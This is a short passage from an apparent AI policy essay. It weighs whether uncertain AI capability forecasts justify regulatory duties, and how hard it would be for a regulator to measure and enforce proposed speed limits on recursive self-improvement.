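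The objection is strongest against burdensome duties. A forecast that can move by a year in three months is a poor basis for ordering a company to stop development. It is a much better basis for keeping logs, planning security and letting evaluators in, because a false alarm then does little harm. A company could start these steps by the 10% date or earlier, and take more disruptive ones only when measurements reach a warning level.

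Amodei's proposed legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would restrict the pace of progress, so they would not depend on predicting a date. But a regulator would have to measure that pace, and a year's results from six models may allow an estimate accurate only to within about seven index points a year. A company progressing at 29 points a year could therefore exceed a limit of 25 for a year without the regulator being able to show it.
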